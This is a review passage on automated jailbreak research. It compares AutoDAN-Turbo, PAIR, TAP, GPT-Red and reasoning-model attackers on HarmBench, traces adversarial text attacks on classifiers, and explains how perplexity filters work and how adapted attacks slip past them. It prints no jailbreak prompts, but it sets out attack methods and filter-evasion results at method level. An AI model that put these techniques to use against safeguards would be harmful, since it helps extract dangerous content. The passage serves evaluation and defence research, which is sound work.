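Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo on the 400 text requests in HarmBench and used the benchmark's own classifier to judge the answers. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the success rate averaged 57.7% over eight models. The runner-up, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight human-devised strategies, averaged 33.1%. The difference is 24.6 percentage points, or 74.3% in relative terms, which is the paper's headline figure. The answers to AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts averaged only 0.25 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, a measure of how useful a harmful answer is.

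The average hides very large differences between models. These are some of the results with a smaller attacker, Gemma-7B, next to HarmBench's figures for other attacks:

| Target | Request alone | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.3% | 53.5% | 51.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.3% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 66.3% |
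| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The attack did no better on Claude 2.1 than making the request directly. The larger attacker raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo to 88.5%, but its average success rate across the eight target models was only 1.3 points higher than Gemma's 56.4%.

The paper gives two figures for Gemma's attack on GPT-4 Turbo, 83.8% in both main tables and 73.8% in the table on human-designed strategies. The main results must use 83.8%, because their reported average of 56.4% would be 55.2% with the lower figure. In the other table, the human-designed strategies raise the rate from 73.8% to 81.9%, but if the starting rate was actually 83.8%, they lowered it. The 73.8% may instead come from a separate run, though the paper doesn't mention one. The discrepancy doesn't affect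 the improvement with the larger attacker, from 88.5% to 93.4%.

Before the final run, AutoDAN-Turbo had also made five passes over the same 400 test requests, with up to 150 attempts at each one per pass. Liu and colleagues gave the other attacks the same total number of iterations, but PAIR and TAP can't carry anything over from one request to the next. On requests from other datasets, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4%, which is good evidence that its strategies don't depend on particular requests.

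The attempts made in those passes also have to be counted. In the final run, a successful attack took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for TAP and 53 for PAIR. But the five passes allow up to 300,000 attempts, and the average leaves out every attack that failed. An attacker who reuses the library many times can spread those attempts over many attacks, but someone with only a few requests would probably be better off with PAIR.

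An independent comparison was less favourable. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, mainly using HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 40.2%, below PAIR at 50.2%. Its results ranged from 11.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% on Qwen3-235B, with 18.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which is based on human-designed strategies, had the highest average, at 66.6%.

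On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues reported about 60% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 17% for PAIR, whereas Xu and colleagues found 40% and 37%. Different attacker models, judges and search budgets could each explain part of the difference. The evidence that a learned library clearly beats PAIR therefore comes mostly from the original AutoDAN-Turbo paper.

AutoDAN-Turbo did better on some other measures. It used about 57,000 tokens per request on Llama-3-8B, compared with 74,000 for PAIR, but took almost four times as long. Its results were also more stable across repeated attempts at the same request, although an attack that fails every time gets a perfect stability score.

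### Spending more search on each request

The original system writes one prompt per turn from the strategies it retrieves. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the library and adds two methods for searching more widely at each turn. In best-of-N, the attacker writes N prompts from the same strategies, sends them all to the target and keeps the one whose answer the scorer rates highest. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It tries several strategies one at a time, keeps the best few, combines each of these with every other strategy, and again keeps the best few.

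The attacker was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the test again used HarmBench:

| Search | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one prompt | 67.8% | 68.9% | 21.2% |
| Best of 2 | 71.0% | 72.4% | 22.4% |
| Best of 4 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 24.9% |
| Best of 8 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 26.1% |
| Beam of 2 | 68.1% | 70.3% | 26.8% |
| Beam of 4 | 76.4% | 83.6% | 28.0% |
| Beam of 8 | 81.3% | 84.5% | 33.7% |

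The returns from best-of-N diminish quickly. Doubling the prompts per turn from four to eight adds only 0.8 points to the success rate on either Llama model. On o4-mini, going from one prompt per turn to eight raises the rate from 21.2% to 26.1%. If every attempt had the same independent 21.2% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 85% of the time. The much lower actual rate suggests that the failures are concentrated in requests that the attack keeps failing on, however often it rephrases the prompt.

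Beam search levels off on Llama-3.1-70B but not on the other two models. Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies is especially useful against strongly aligned models. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a given number of queries, because a beam of eight uses more queries than a best of eight. The beam algorithm starts from a pool larger than the beam, so a beam of eight needs at least nine strategies. Testing eight of them singly and then extending each with the other eight takes 72 prompts per turn.

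In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared methods for making a model violate its system prompt, using equal query budgets. An attacker that could read each result before writing its next attempt did better than one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Part of the benefit of extra queries therefore seems to come from reading the results of failed attempts.

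### When the scorer is wrong

In all these attacks, a model judges which answers are promising and when to stop the search. If it wrongly accepts a useless answer, the search ends without a successful attack. This becomes more likely with more candidates. If a scorer wrongly accepts one failed answer in ten, the chance of at least one false success among eight independent failures is 57%. Best-of-N then selects a false success because it has the highest score.

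In AutoDAN-Reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the prompts and scored the answers, so any misunderstanding of the request could affect both. Liu and Xiao used HarmBench's separate classifier for the final results, so DeepSeek-R1's scoring mistakes don't inflate the published success rates, but they could still cause a search to stop too early.

In a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Nicola Franco measured how often scorers make such mistakes when current models are attacked. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), five judge models from different companies re-examined every answer that the scorer had flagged as a success, and at least four had to agree to confirm it. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they confirmed 54% of TAP's apparent successes and only 15.5% of PAIR's. PAIR stops once its scorer reports a success,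 so false successes may have ended many attacks that could still have worked.

### Automated attackers and recent models

Reasoning models can now run such an attack with hardly any supporting software. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them a system prompt and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without a strategy library or search algorithm. Unlike in PAIR, the target model had the whole conversation in its context.

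The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of 70 requests produced the most harmful grade of answer for at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. The rates for individual targets are more informative, although they also count a success by any of the four attackers. They ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3-235B did so on 12.86% because it often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's.

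Franco tested Opus 4.8 and two later Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, with open-weight models as attackers. The table gives the share of requests that led to a confirmed jailbreak:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, counting only prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

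These rates are far below those in TAP's original paper, but they still amount to hundreds of harmful answers per model, obtained without a human expert. Fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models they were tested on. Prompts that adapt to the target evidently still have an advantage over fixed ones.

The newest of the three models did worst, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the prompts in the two attacks, and its advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP nearly disappears when only answered prompts are counted. All the rates probably somewhat understate how often the attacks succeed against the models themselves, because the judges never saw answers that the scorer had rejected. But a commercial service adds filters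 and monitoring that the test left out.

More than half of TAP's apparent successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, and the third added little. Franco concludes that further search yields diminishing returns, but the tree was only three steps deep, so the result doesn't show what a much longer search would find.

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. GPT-Red practised against a varied group of defending models that were themselves learning to resist. It stores what it learns in its weights, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo uses a library. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, but with several defenders it learned to look for the weaknesses of each.

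GPT-Red was trained mostly on prompt injection, but also on jailbreaks. For the jailbreaks, the researchers explicitly required natural text, rejecting attacks that didn't resemble a plausible user's conversation. They also often let the attacker see token probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't see.

In a prompt-injection test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human experts had, and more than GPT-5.5 did with the same tools. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in that test fell below 4%. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's methods. On harder sets of attacks, and on kinds of tasks excluded from its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

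## Text-rewriting attacks on classifiers

Researchers used genetic and gradient searches over text to attack classifiers for years before anyone used them to write jailbreaks. Classifiers are models that sort text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A text-rewriting attack changes the wording so that the classifier picks a different category, although a human reader would not. Both AutoDAN methods took many of their techniques from this work, but they dropped the requirement that the new text keep the original meaning, which had made the earlier attacks difficult.

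### The constrained search

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, define the problem precisely. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to a text $x$, let $c(x)$ be the correct label, and let $d$ measure how far apart two texts are. A rewrite $x'$ is adversarial if

$$f(x')\neq c(x')=c(x)=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x')<\epsilon$$

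In words, the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels the rewrite, although both have the same correct label. The rewrite must also stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

Take the review "My kids and I thought the movie was terrible", and suppose a classifier responds to changes like this:

| Change | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|
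| None | 0.10 | negative |
| "movie" to "picture" | 0.25 | negative |
| "terrible" to "dreadful" | 0.38 | negative |
| Both of these | 0.57 | negative |
| "terrible" to "terrific" | 0.96 | positive |

Replacing both "movie" and "terrible" produces a successful attack. Replacing "terrible" with "terrific" changes the classifier's output the most, but it doesn't count as an attack because it makes the review favourable, so the classifier's new label is correct.

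A program can compute $f$ but not $c$, so an attack has to rely on rules that usually preserve the correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort these rules into four kinds, which require the rewrite to keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered to a reader.

The rules a rewrite must follow depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated PDF don't care if it has obviously been altered, as long as they can read it. Requiring the rewrite to keep the original meaning can also be a mistake. If a classifier separates modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

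The search can also run in the opposite direction. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, look for the rewrite most similar to the original among those that fool the classifier:

$$\max_{x'}\;S(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Maheshwary and colleagues' attack replaces up to 30% of a text's words with random synonyms until the classifier's label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the text misclassified, and uses a genetic search to choose remaining synonyms that make the text more similar to the original. Because the search starts from a text that already fools the classifier, it needs only the predicted label, not probabilities or the graded loss that Zou and colleagues needed for GCG.

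### The genetic attack of 2018

The closest ancestor of genetic AutoDAN is the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The attacker sees the classifier's labels and confidence scores, but not its internals.

The basic operation replaces a single word. The algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions. It then narrows down the possible replacements in three steps:

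1. It finds the eight nearest words in a space of word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words close together, and discards any that are too far away. Ordinary word vectors can put "good" near "bad", since both appear in the same contexts, so the researchers used vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.
2. A language model ranks the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the algorithm keeps the best four.
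3. The algorithm tries each remaining candidate on the classifier and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The algorithm creates the first generation by applying this operation to the original text 60 times, each time producing a slightly different version. The fitness of a version is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. If the classifier gives the fittest version that label, the search ends. Otherwise that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm draws pairs of parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness. It creates each child by choosing each word at random from one parent or the other and then replacing one more word. The search ends in failure after 20 generations.

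Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 film reviews and on 500 examples of textual entailment, where a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the entailment examples, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

| | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 70% |
| Words changed, on average | 14.7% | 23% |
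| Maximum share of words changed | 20% | 25% |

Repeating the same word-replacement step on a single text, rather than a population of texts, succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Entailment is harder to attack because the sentences average nine words, so the limit allows only two changes. The two changes in the nine-word review above come to 22%, which would have exceeded the limit for film reviews.

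### Set beside genetic AutoDAN

Genetic AutoDAN has the same overall structure, but most of the operators work differently:

| Step | Alzantot and colleagues | Genetic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | The original text with one word changed | Rewrites of a hand-written jailbreak by GPT-4 |
| Fitness | Probability of the wrong label | Log-probability of the target opening |
| Kept unchanged | The fittest version | The fittest 10% |
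| Crossover | Word by word | Groups of sentences |
| Mutation | One tested synonym in every child | A rewrite by GPT-4 in 1% of children |
| Limit on changes | 20% or 25% of words | None |
| End of search | The label changes | The answer contains no refusal phrase |

Selection is nearly identical in practice, because Liu and colleagues also choose parents in proportion to how likely they make the desired output.

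The two attacks need different crossover methods because their starting populations differ. In the 2018 attack, all versions are copies of one text, so words in the same position are either identical or near-synonyms, and mixing two parents word by word usually gives a readable sentence. Genetic AutoDAN starts from GPT-4's rewrites, which differ in sentence structure. Mixing those word by word would produce nonsense, so it exchanges whole sentences.

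The 2018 attack relies much more on mutation than genetic AutoDAN does. Every child gets a word replacement chosen by testing candidates on the classifier. Genetic AutoDAN only rarely has GPT-4 rewrite a prompt, and it adds the rewrites to the population untested. Its separate word search is more like the older mutation, but it neither tests each swap on the target model nor uses a language model to check that a synonym fits its sentence. Testing every swap would have taken a lot of computation, since each test means running a chatbot with seven billion parameters instead of a small classifier.

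### From HotFlip to gradient AutoDAN

Gradient AutoDAN also descends from an attack on classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed single characters to make a news classifier misjudge an article's topic. If $J$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, the estimated effect of changing character $a$ to character $b$ at some position is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

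One forward and one backward pass through the model provide this estimate for every possible change. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story about a South African township from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Combining several changes fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. People could still read the altered text, naming the topic with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% on unaltered articles.

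Whole words were much harder to swap. Changing a word can easily change the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were similar and belonged to the same part of speech. They also did not replace the most common words. Under these rules, they found only 41 film reviews that the classifier mislabelled after one or two words were changed, 2% of those it had originally labelled correctly.

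Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, stopped rewording the input. They searched for a short string, or trigger, that produces a chosen wrong label $\tilde{y}$ when placed in front of any input $t$:

$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\right]$$

The search starts with a filler word repeated several times and uses HotFlip's estimate to choose replacements. The researchers excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would be a trivial solution. A one-word trigger reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, a trigger of three unrelated words reduced it to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

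Wallace et al. also attacked GPT-2 by searching for a trigger that made about thirty racist sentences more probable. When the trigger was placed before a user's text, GPT-2 produced similar content even if the text had nothing to do with race. A trigger made on the smallest GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. The attack already had most of the parts of GCG, including text added to an intact input and a search that raises the probability of chosen output. But it was not a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests.

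Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same kind of search for a harmless purpose, finding out what a language model had already learned. A badly worded question can hide that knowledge, so AutoPrompt adds trigger tokens that make the model more likely to fill in a blank correctly. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, its best prompt, a string of unrelated words, gave an accuracy of 91.4% with RoBERTa, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote.

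AutoPrompt is also the source of the two steps, a gradient-based shortlist followed by exact scoring, that GCG and gradient AutoDAN use.

A method called ARCA added readability to this kind of search before gradient AutoDAN did. According to Zhu and colleagues, ARCA combined AutoPrompt's two steps with a perplexity term, but its readable prompts were at most three tokens long, too short to jailbreak a model.

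Attacks on classifiers had also moved from gibberish to readable text, three years before AutoDAN. Wallace and colleagues' triggers are easy to spot, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presented triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. It concluded that such attacks can be harder to detect than researchers had thought. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural-looking triggers, against classifiers of film reviews and similar text, and proposes training models on the triggers to make the models more robust.

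### Paraphrases and filled blanks

Replacing individual words produces only a small share of the possible ways to say the same thing. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, for example with a translation system trained to produce a different sentence structure. Others apply general rewriting rules meant to preserve the meaning. A perfect paraphrase would automatically satisfy the definition, but Wang and colleagues point out that these systems often have trouble preserving meaning.

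Another group of attacks uses masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to fill in blanks. The attack hides a word, uses the model to generate replacements, and tests them on the classifier. BERT-Attack and BAE work mainly this way, and CLARE can also insert words or merge two into one. The results tend to fit their context well, but they can reverse the meaning. For example, "wonderful" fits the blank in "the movie was ___" as well as "dreadful" does.

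### How often the meaning survives

Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label the sentiment of 100 rewritten reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much the rewrites differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The paper describes the average rating of 2.23 as a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

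Morris and colleagues suspected that asking people whether two sentences were similar was too lenient, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, regardless of which words changed. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Alzantot's attack scored 2.70 and a later one, TextFooler, scored 3.28, both well below 4 ("agree"). For example, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

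*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of the altered texts produced by four word-replacement attacks do not preserve the original meaning. The estimate combines crowdworkers' ratings of individual replacements with the number of words an attack typically replaces. The crowdworkers compared original and replacement words, with and without the surrounding text, and in both cases tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning.

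These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the formal definition requires only that the correct label stay the same. A rewrite can change the meaning of a negative film review and still leave it negative. Most of Alzantot's rewrites seem to meet the formal requirement, but few keep the original meaning.

The largest of these studies measured both. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge the output of nine attacks on three collections of reviews. These are the results for five of the attacks, including a faster version of Alzantot's:

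| Text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | n/a |
| Alzantot's attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers gave 28% of the rewrites a different label from the original. But they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. The test may also have made the attacks look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones.

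Readers often could not recover the original opinion from BAE and CLARE rewrites. Their accuracy of 55.4% was little better than guessing between the two possible labels. Yet they suspected these rewrites less often than average. Both attacks use masked language models, which are good at producing text that looks normal but evidently not at preserving the original meaning.

Morris and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed when they have to preserve meaning. They required replacement words and rewritten sentences to be much more similar to the originals, with thresholds based on human ratings, and rejected any rewrite that introduced a grammatical error. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 91.1% to 10.6%. With the same original and stricter rules, the success rate of Alzantot's genetic search fell from 95.0% to 12.0%. Under the stricter rules, readers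 agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept the meaning. The strict thresholds probably also reject some good rewrites, so a careful attacker could succeed more often.

TextFooler's developers had reported higher success rates than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic search, but with looser rules about which words counted as synonyms. Under the equal rules of this experiment, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

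*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people choose the replacement words. They produced many successful rewrites with far less computation than the algorithms needed, but their text was no more natural than that of the best algorithms and preserved the sentiment no better. The difficulty of keeping rewrites natural and faithful therefore seems to lie partly in the task, since English may not have enough true synonyms to fool a classifier with every sentence.

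### Evolutionary attacks in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that changes how Alzantot's method finds replacement words. Alzantot's method looks for words close to the original, whereas GAversary hides the original word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate what kind of word belongs in the gap, and takes the closest matches as candidates. It then keeps the candidate that most helps the attack.

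The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers before and after three attacks. A2T is an attack that uses gradients to decide which words to replace with synonyms:

| Classifier and text | Before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, film reviews | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| WordCNN, news topics | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
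| BERT, news topics | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary did the most damage in every case, but it also changed the most words, about 21% in film reviews compared with 11% to 14% for the other two attacks. It doesn't limit how much the rewritten text can differ from the original. As in the comparison between TextFooler and Alzantot's attack, the results don't show whether the advantage came from a better search or from looser rules.

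GAversary overturned about 77% of BERT's correct sentiment labels on film reviews, but only 23% of its correct topic labels on news articles. An article about football probably contains many words that point to sport, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two adjectives.

Singh and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into numbers and compares them, to check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, and didn't ask people to judge. GAversary's rewrites of film reviews had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.84 to the originals. Morris and colleagues had needed a threshold of 0.98 before people agreed that the meaning was the same. The gap is wide, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the studies may have used different encoders.

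Some of the published rewrites keep the topic of the original text but change its facts. For example, GAversary changed "Congress" to "Senate" in a headline, which the paper describes as subtle. All three attacks replaced names with other names, such as Melbourne with another Australian city, because names that appear in similar contexts have similar word vectors. The paper suggests detecting names and leaving them unchanged.

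### What changes when the target is a chatbot

A classifier attack starts from a particular text and has to stay close to it, while a suffix attack such as GCG can add any text to an unchanged request. Zou and colleagues consider the suffix attack a cleaner problem, because an aligned model shouldn't produce harmful content however someone words the prompt. Refusal remains correct whatever text is added, so nobody has to check whether the suffix has changed the correct label.

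They think the older problem of attacking classifiers may have delayed attacks like theirs. The hard part of attacking a classifier was changing the text without changing its true category, and an odd label on a string of junk is little evidence that the classifier is broken. The same kind of junk can make a chatbot give a harmful answer, which is a failure whatever the prompt looks like.

When an attack rewrites text to fool a classifier, a program can check whether the label changed, but a person has to judge whether the text kept its meaning. A jailbreak prompt needs no such check on the input, but a judge has to read the model's answer and decide whether it fulfils the request. If the attack rewords the request, as PAIR and TAP do, the model may comply with a milder request that the attacker never wanted answered, so the judge has to compare the answer with the original request.

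Text-rewriting attacks and jailbreaks also have different readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news and phishing emails have to fool people after they get past the filter, so a rewrite that sounds odd or loses the message is useless to the attacker. The person who reads the answer to a jailbreak is usually the attacker, who knows the prompt is strange and doesn't mind.

For attacks on language models in general, Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation, measured in runs of the model, rather than the changes to the text. Research on images usually limits the changes, because the surprising thing was that an altered picture could look normal to a person and still fool a machine. But people don't normally check what users send to a chatbot, so Jain and colleagues see little value in making attacks invisible. The attacker can add any text up to the length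 that the model can read, which is rarely a practical limit.

But the perplexity filter in the same paper restores a limit on what the text can look like, and both AutoDAN methods set out to meet it. (A guard model adds another obstacle, since it is itself a classifier that the attacker has to fool.)

A limit on perplexity is still much looser than a requirement to preserve meaning. A perplexity filter checks whether a prompt resembles ordinary language, whereas a text-rewriting attack has to keep the meaning of one particular text. Genetic AutoDAN can replace a sentence with one that makes a different point, and gradient AutoDAN can move to any subject that helps, provided that the words follow each other naturally. BAE and CLARE count as poor attacks on classifiers because their fluent rewrites so often lose the original meaning, but a perplexity filter would not reject text for that reason.

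## Comparing attacks under a shared limit on fluency

A perplexity filter can serve as a common test for attacks only if everyone measures perplexity the same way, and the two AutoDAN papers don't. Liu and colleagues report an average perplexity of about 1,500 for GCG's attacks on Vicuna-7B, while Zhu and colleagues report about 288,000.

Liu and colleagues scored whole prompts with GPT-2, whereas Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, using Vicuna-13B. Including the request makes a large difference by itself. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 288,000 follows a 15-token request with a perplexity of 50, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 7,000. The different scoring models probably account for much of the remaining gap. Early stopping may also have left exclamation marks in some of Liu and colleagues' suffixes, which would lower the perplexity further.

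Perplexity scores also depend on the vocabulary. Vicuna's has 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. A score of 288,000 therefore means that Vicuna-13B gave GCG's tokens, on average, about one-ninth of that probability. GPT-2 has a larger vocabulary and splits text differently.

The scores for the readable attacks have the same problem. On Vicuna-7B, genetic AutoDAN's prompts averaged 46 and gradient AutoDAN's suffixes averaged 12, but this doesn't show that gradient AutoDAN produces more fluent text.

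Scoring each prompt with the model under attack doesn't solve this, because the limit then changes from one target to the next. If an attack works on one model and fails on another, the reason could be better safety training or just a stricter filter.

### A filter built from pairs of tokens

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of fluency that doesn't depend on the model under attack. They counted how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code. The counts form a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it.

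Let $C(a)$ be the number of times token $a$ occurs, $C(a,b)$ the number of times $b$ comes directly after it, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, here 32,000. The model adds one to the count of every pair, so that a pair it has never encountered doesn't get a probability of zero:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

The filter moves a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

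$$\mathrm{PPL}_2(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt passes if every window scores below 38,276.

Suppose "pancake" occurs 968,000 times in the collection and "recipe" follows it 999 times. The probability of "recipe" after "pancake" is 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or one in a thousand. If a token occurs 100 million times and another token never follows it, that pair has a probability of about one in 100 million. A window with seven pairs as likely as "pancake recipe" has a perplexity of 1,000. If two of the seven are unseen pairs like the one above, the perplexity is about 27,000, which still passes the filter. If three are unseen, it is about 139,000, and the filter rejects the prompt.

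Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of eight-token stretches of ordinary text would pass, using text excluded from the counts. About 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary chatbot instructions also passed. Models that use more than one previous token separated attacks from ordinary text less well. Many ordinary sequences of three or more tokens never occur even in a trillion tokens, so the threshold has to allow unseen sequences.

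The filter needs only a table of counts, so checking a candidate takes the attacker almost no computation. Boreiko and colleagues chose it deliberately, arguing that a slow filter can make a model look robust simply because researchers run out of computing time before their attacks succeed.

The filter is part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and which defences are in place. The attacker sends a single message and may use the model's weights, but can't remove the system prompt or write the beginning of the answer. Every model gets the safety-focused system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama-2. The researchers also count the arithmetic operations each attack performs, including those of any helper models.

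### Five attacks on ten models

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests and the benchmark's own classifier as judge. The attacks were GCG, genetic AutoDAN, PAIR, BEAST and a random-search attack. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Random search places the request in a hand-written template, adds a suffix, then changes the suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the target opening more likely. They did not test gradient AutoDAN.

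They ran each attack in its original form and in an adapted form that discards candidates failing the filter during the search. The table gives average success rates over the ten models:

| Attack | Original, no filter | Original, with filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
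| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper gives 9% as GCG's average with the filter and no adaptation, but its ten individual results average about 1%.)

The filter stops almost every prompt from the two strongest attacks in their original form. When the attacks are adapted to evade it, they regain most of their lost effectiveness. Testing only the original attacks therefore greatly overstates how much protection the filter gives.

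Jain and colleagues had earlier got much poorer results by adding perplexity to GCG's loss, so the search had to keep balancing low perplexity against producing the target opening. The adapted GCG of Boreiko and colleagues instead accepts any suffix within the limit and optimizes only for the target opening. The thresholds also differ, and the two studies don't show how much each difference contributed to the better results.

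The results also suggest that designing attacks to be readable doesn't make them stronger. The filter only slightly lowers the success rates of PAIR, BEAST and genetic AutoDAN, because most of their prompts already pass it, but those rates were lower to begin with. In the AutoDAN papers' filter tests, the readable attacks did far better than GCG, but those tests used versions of GCG that either ignored the filter or used the weighted penalty.

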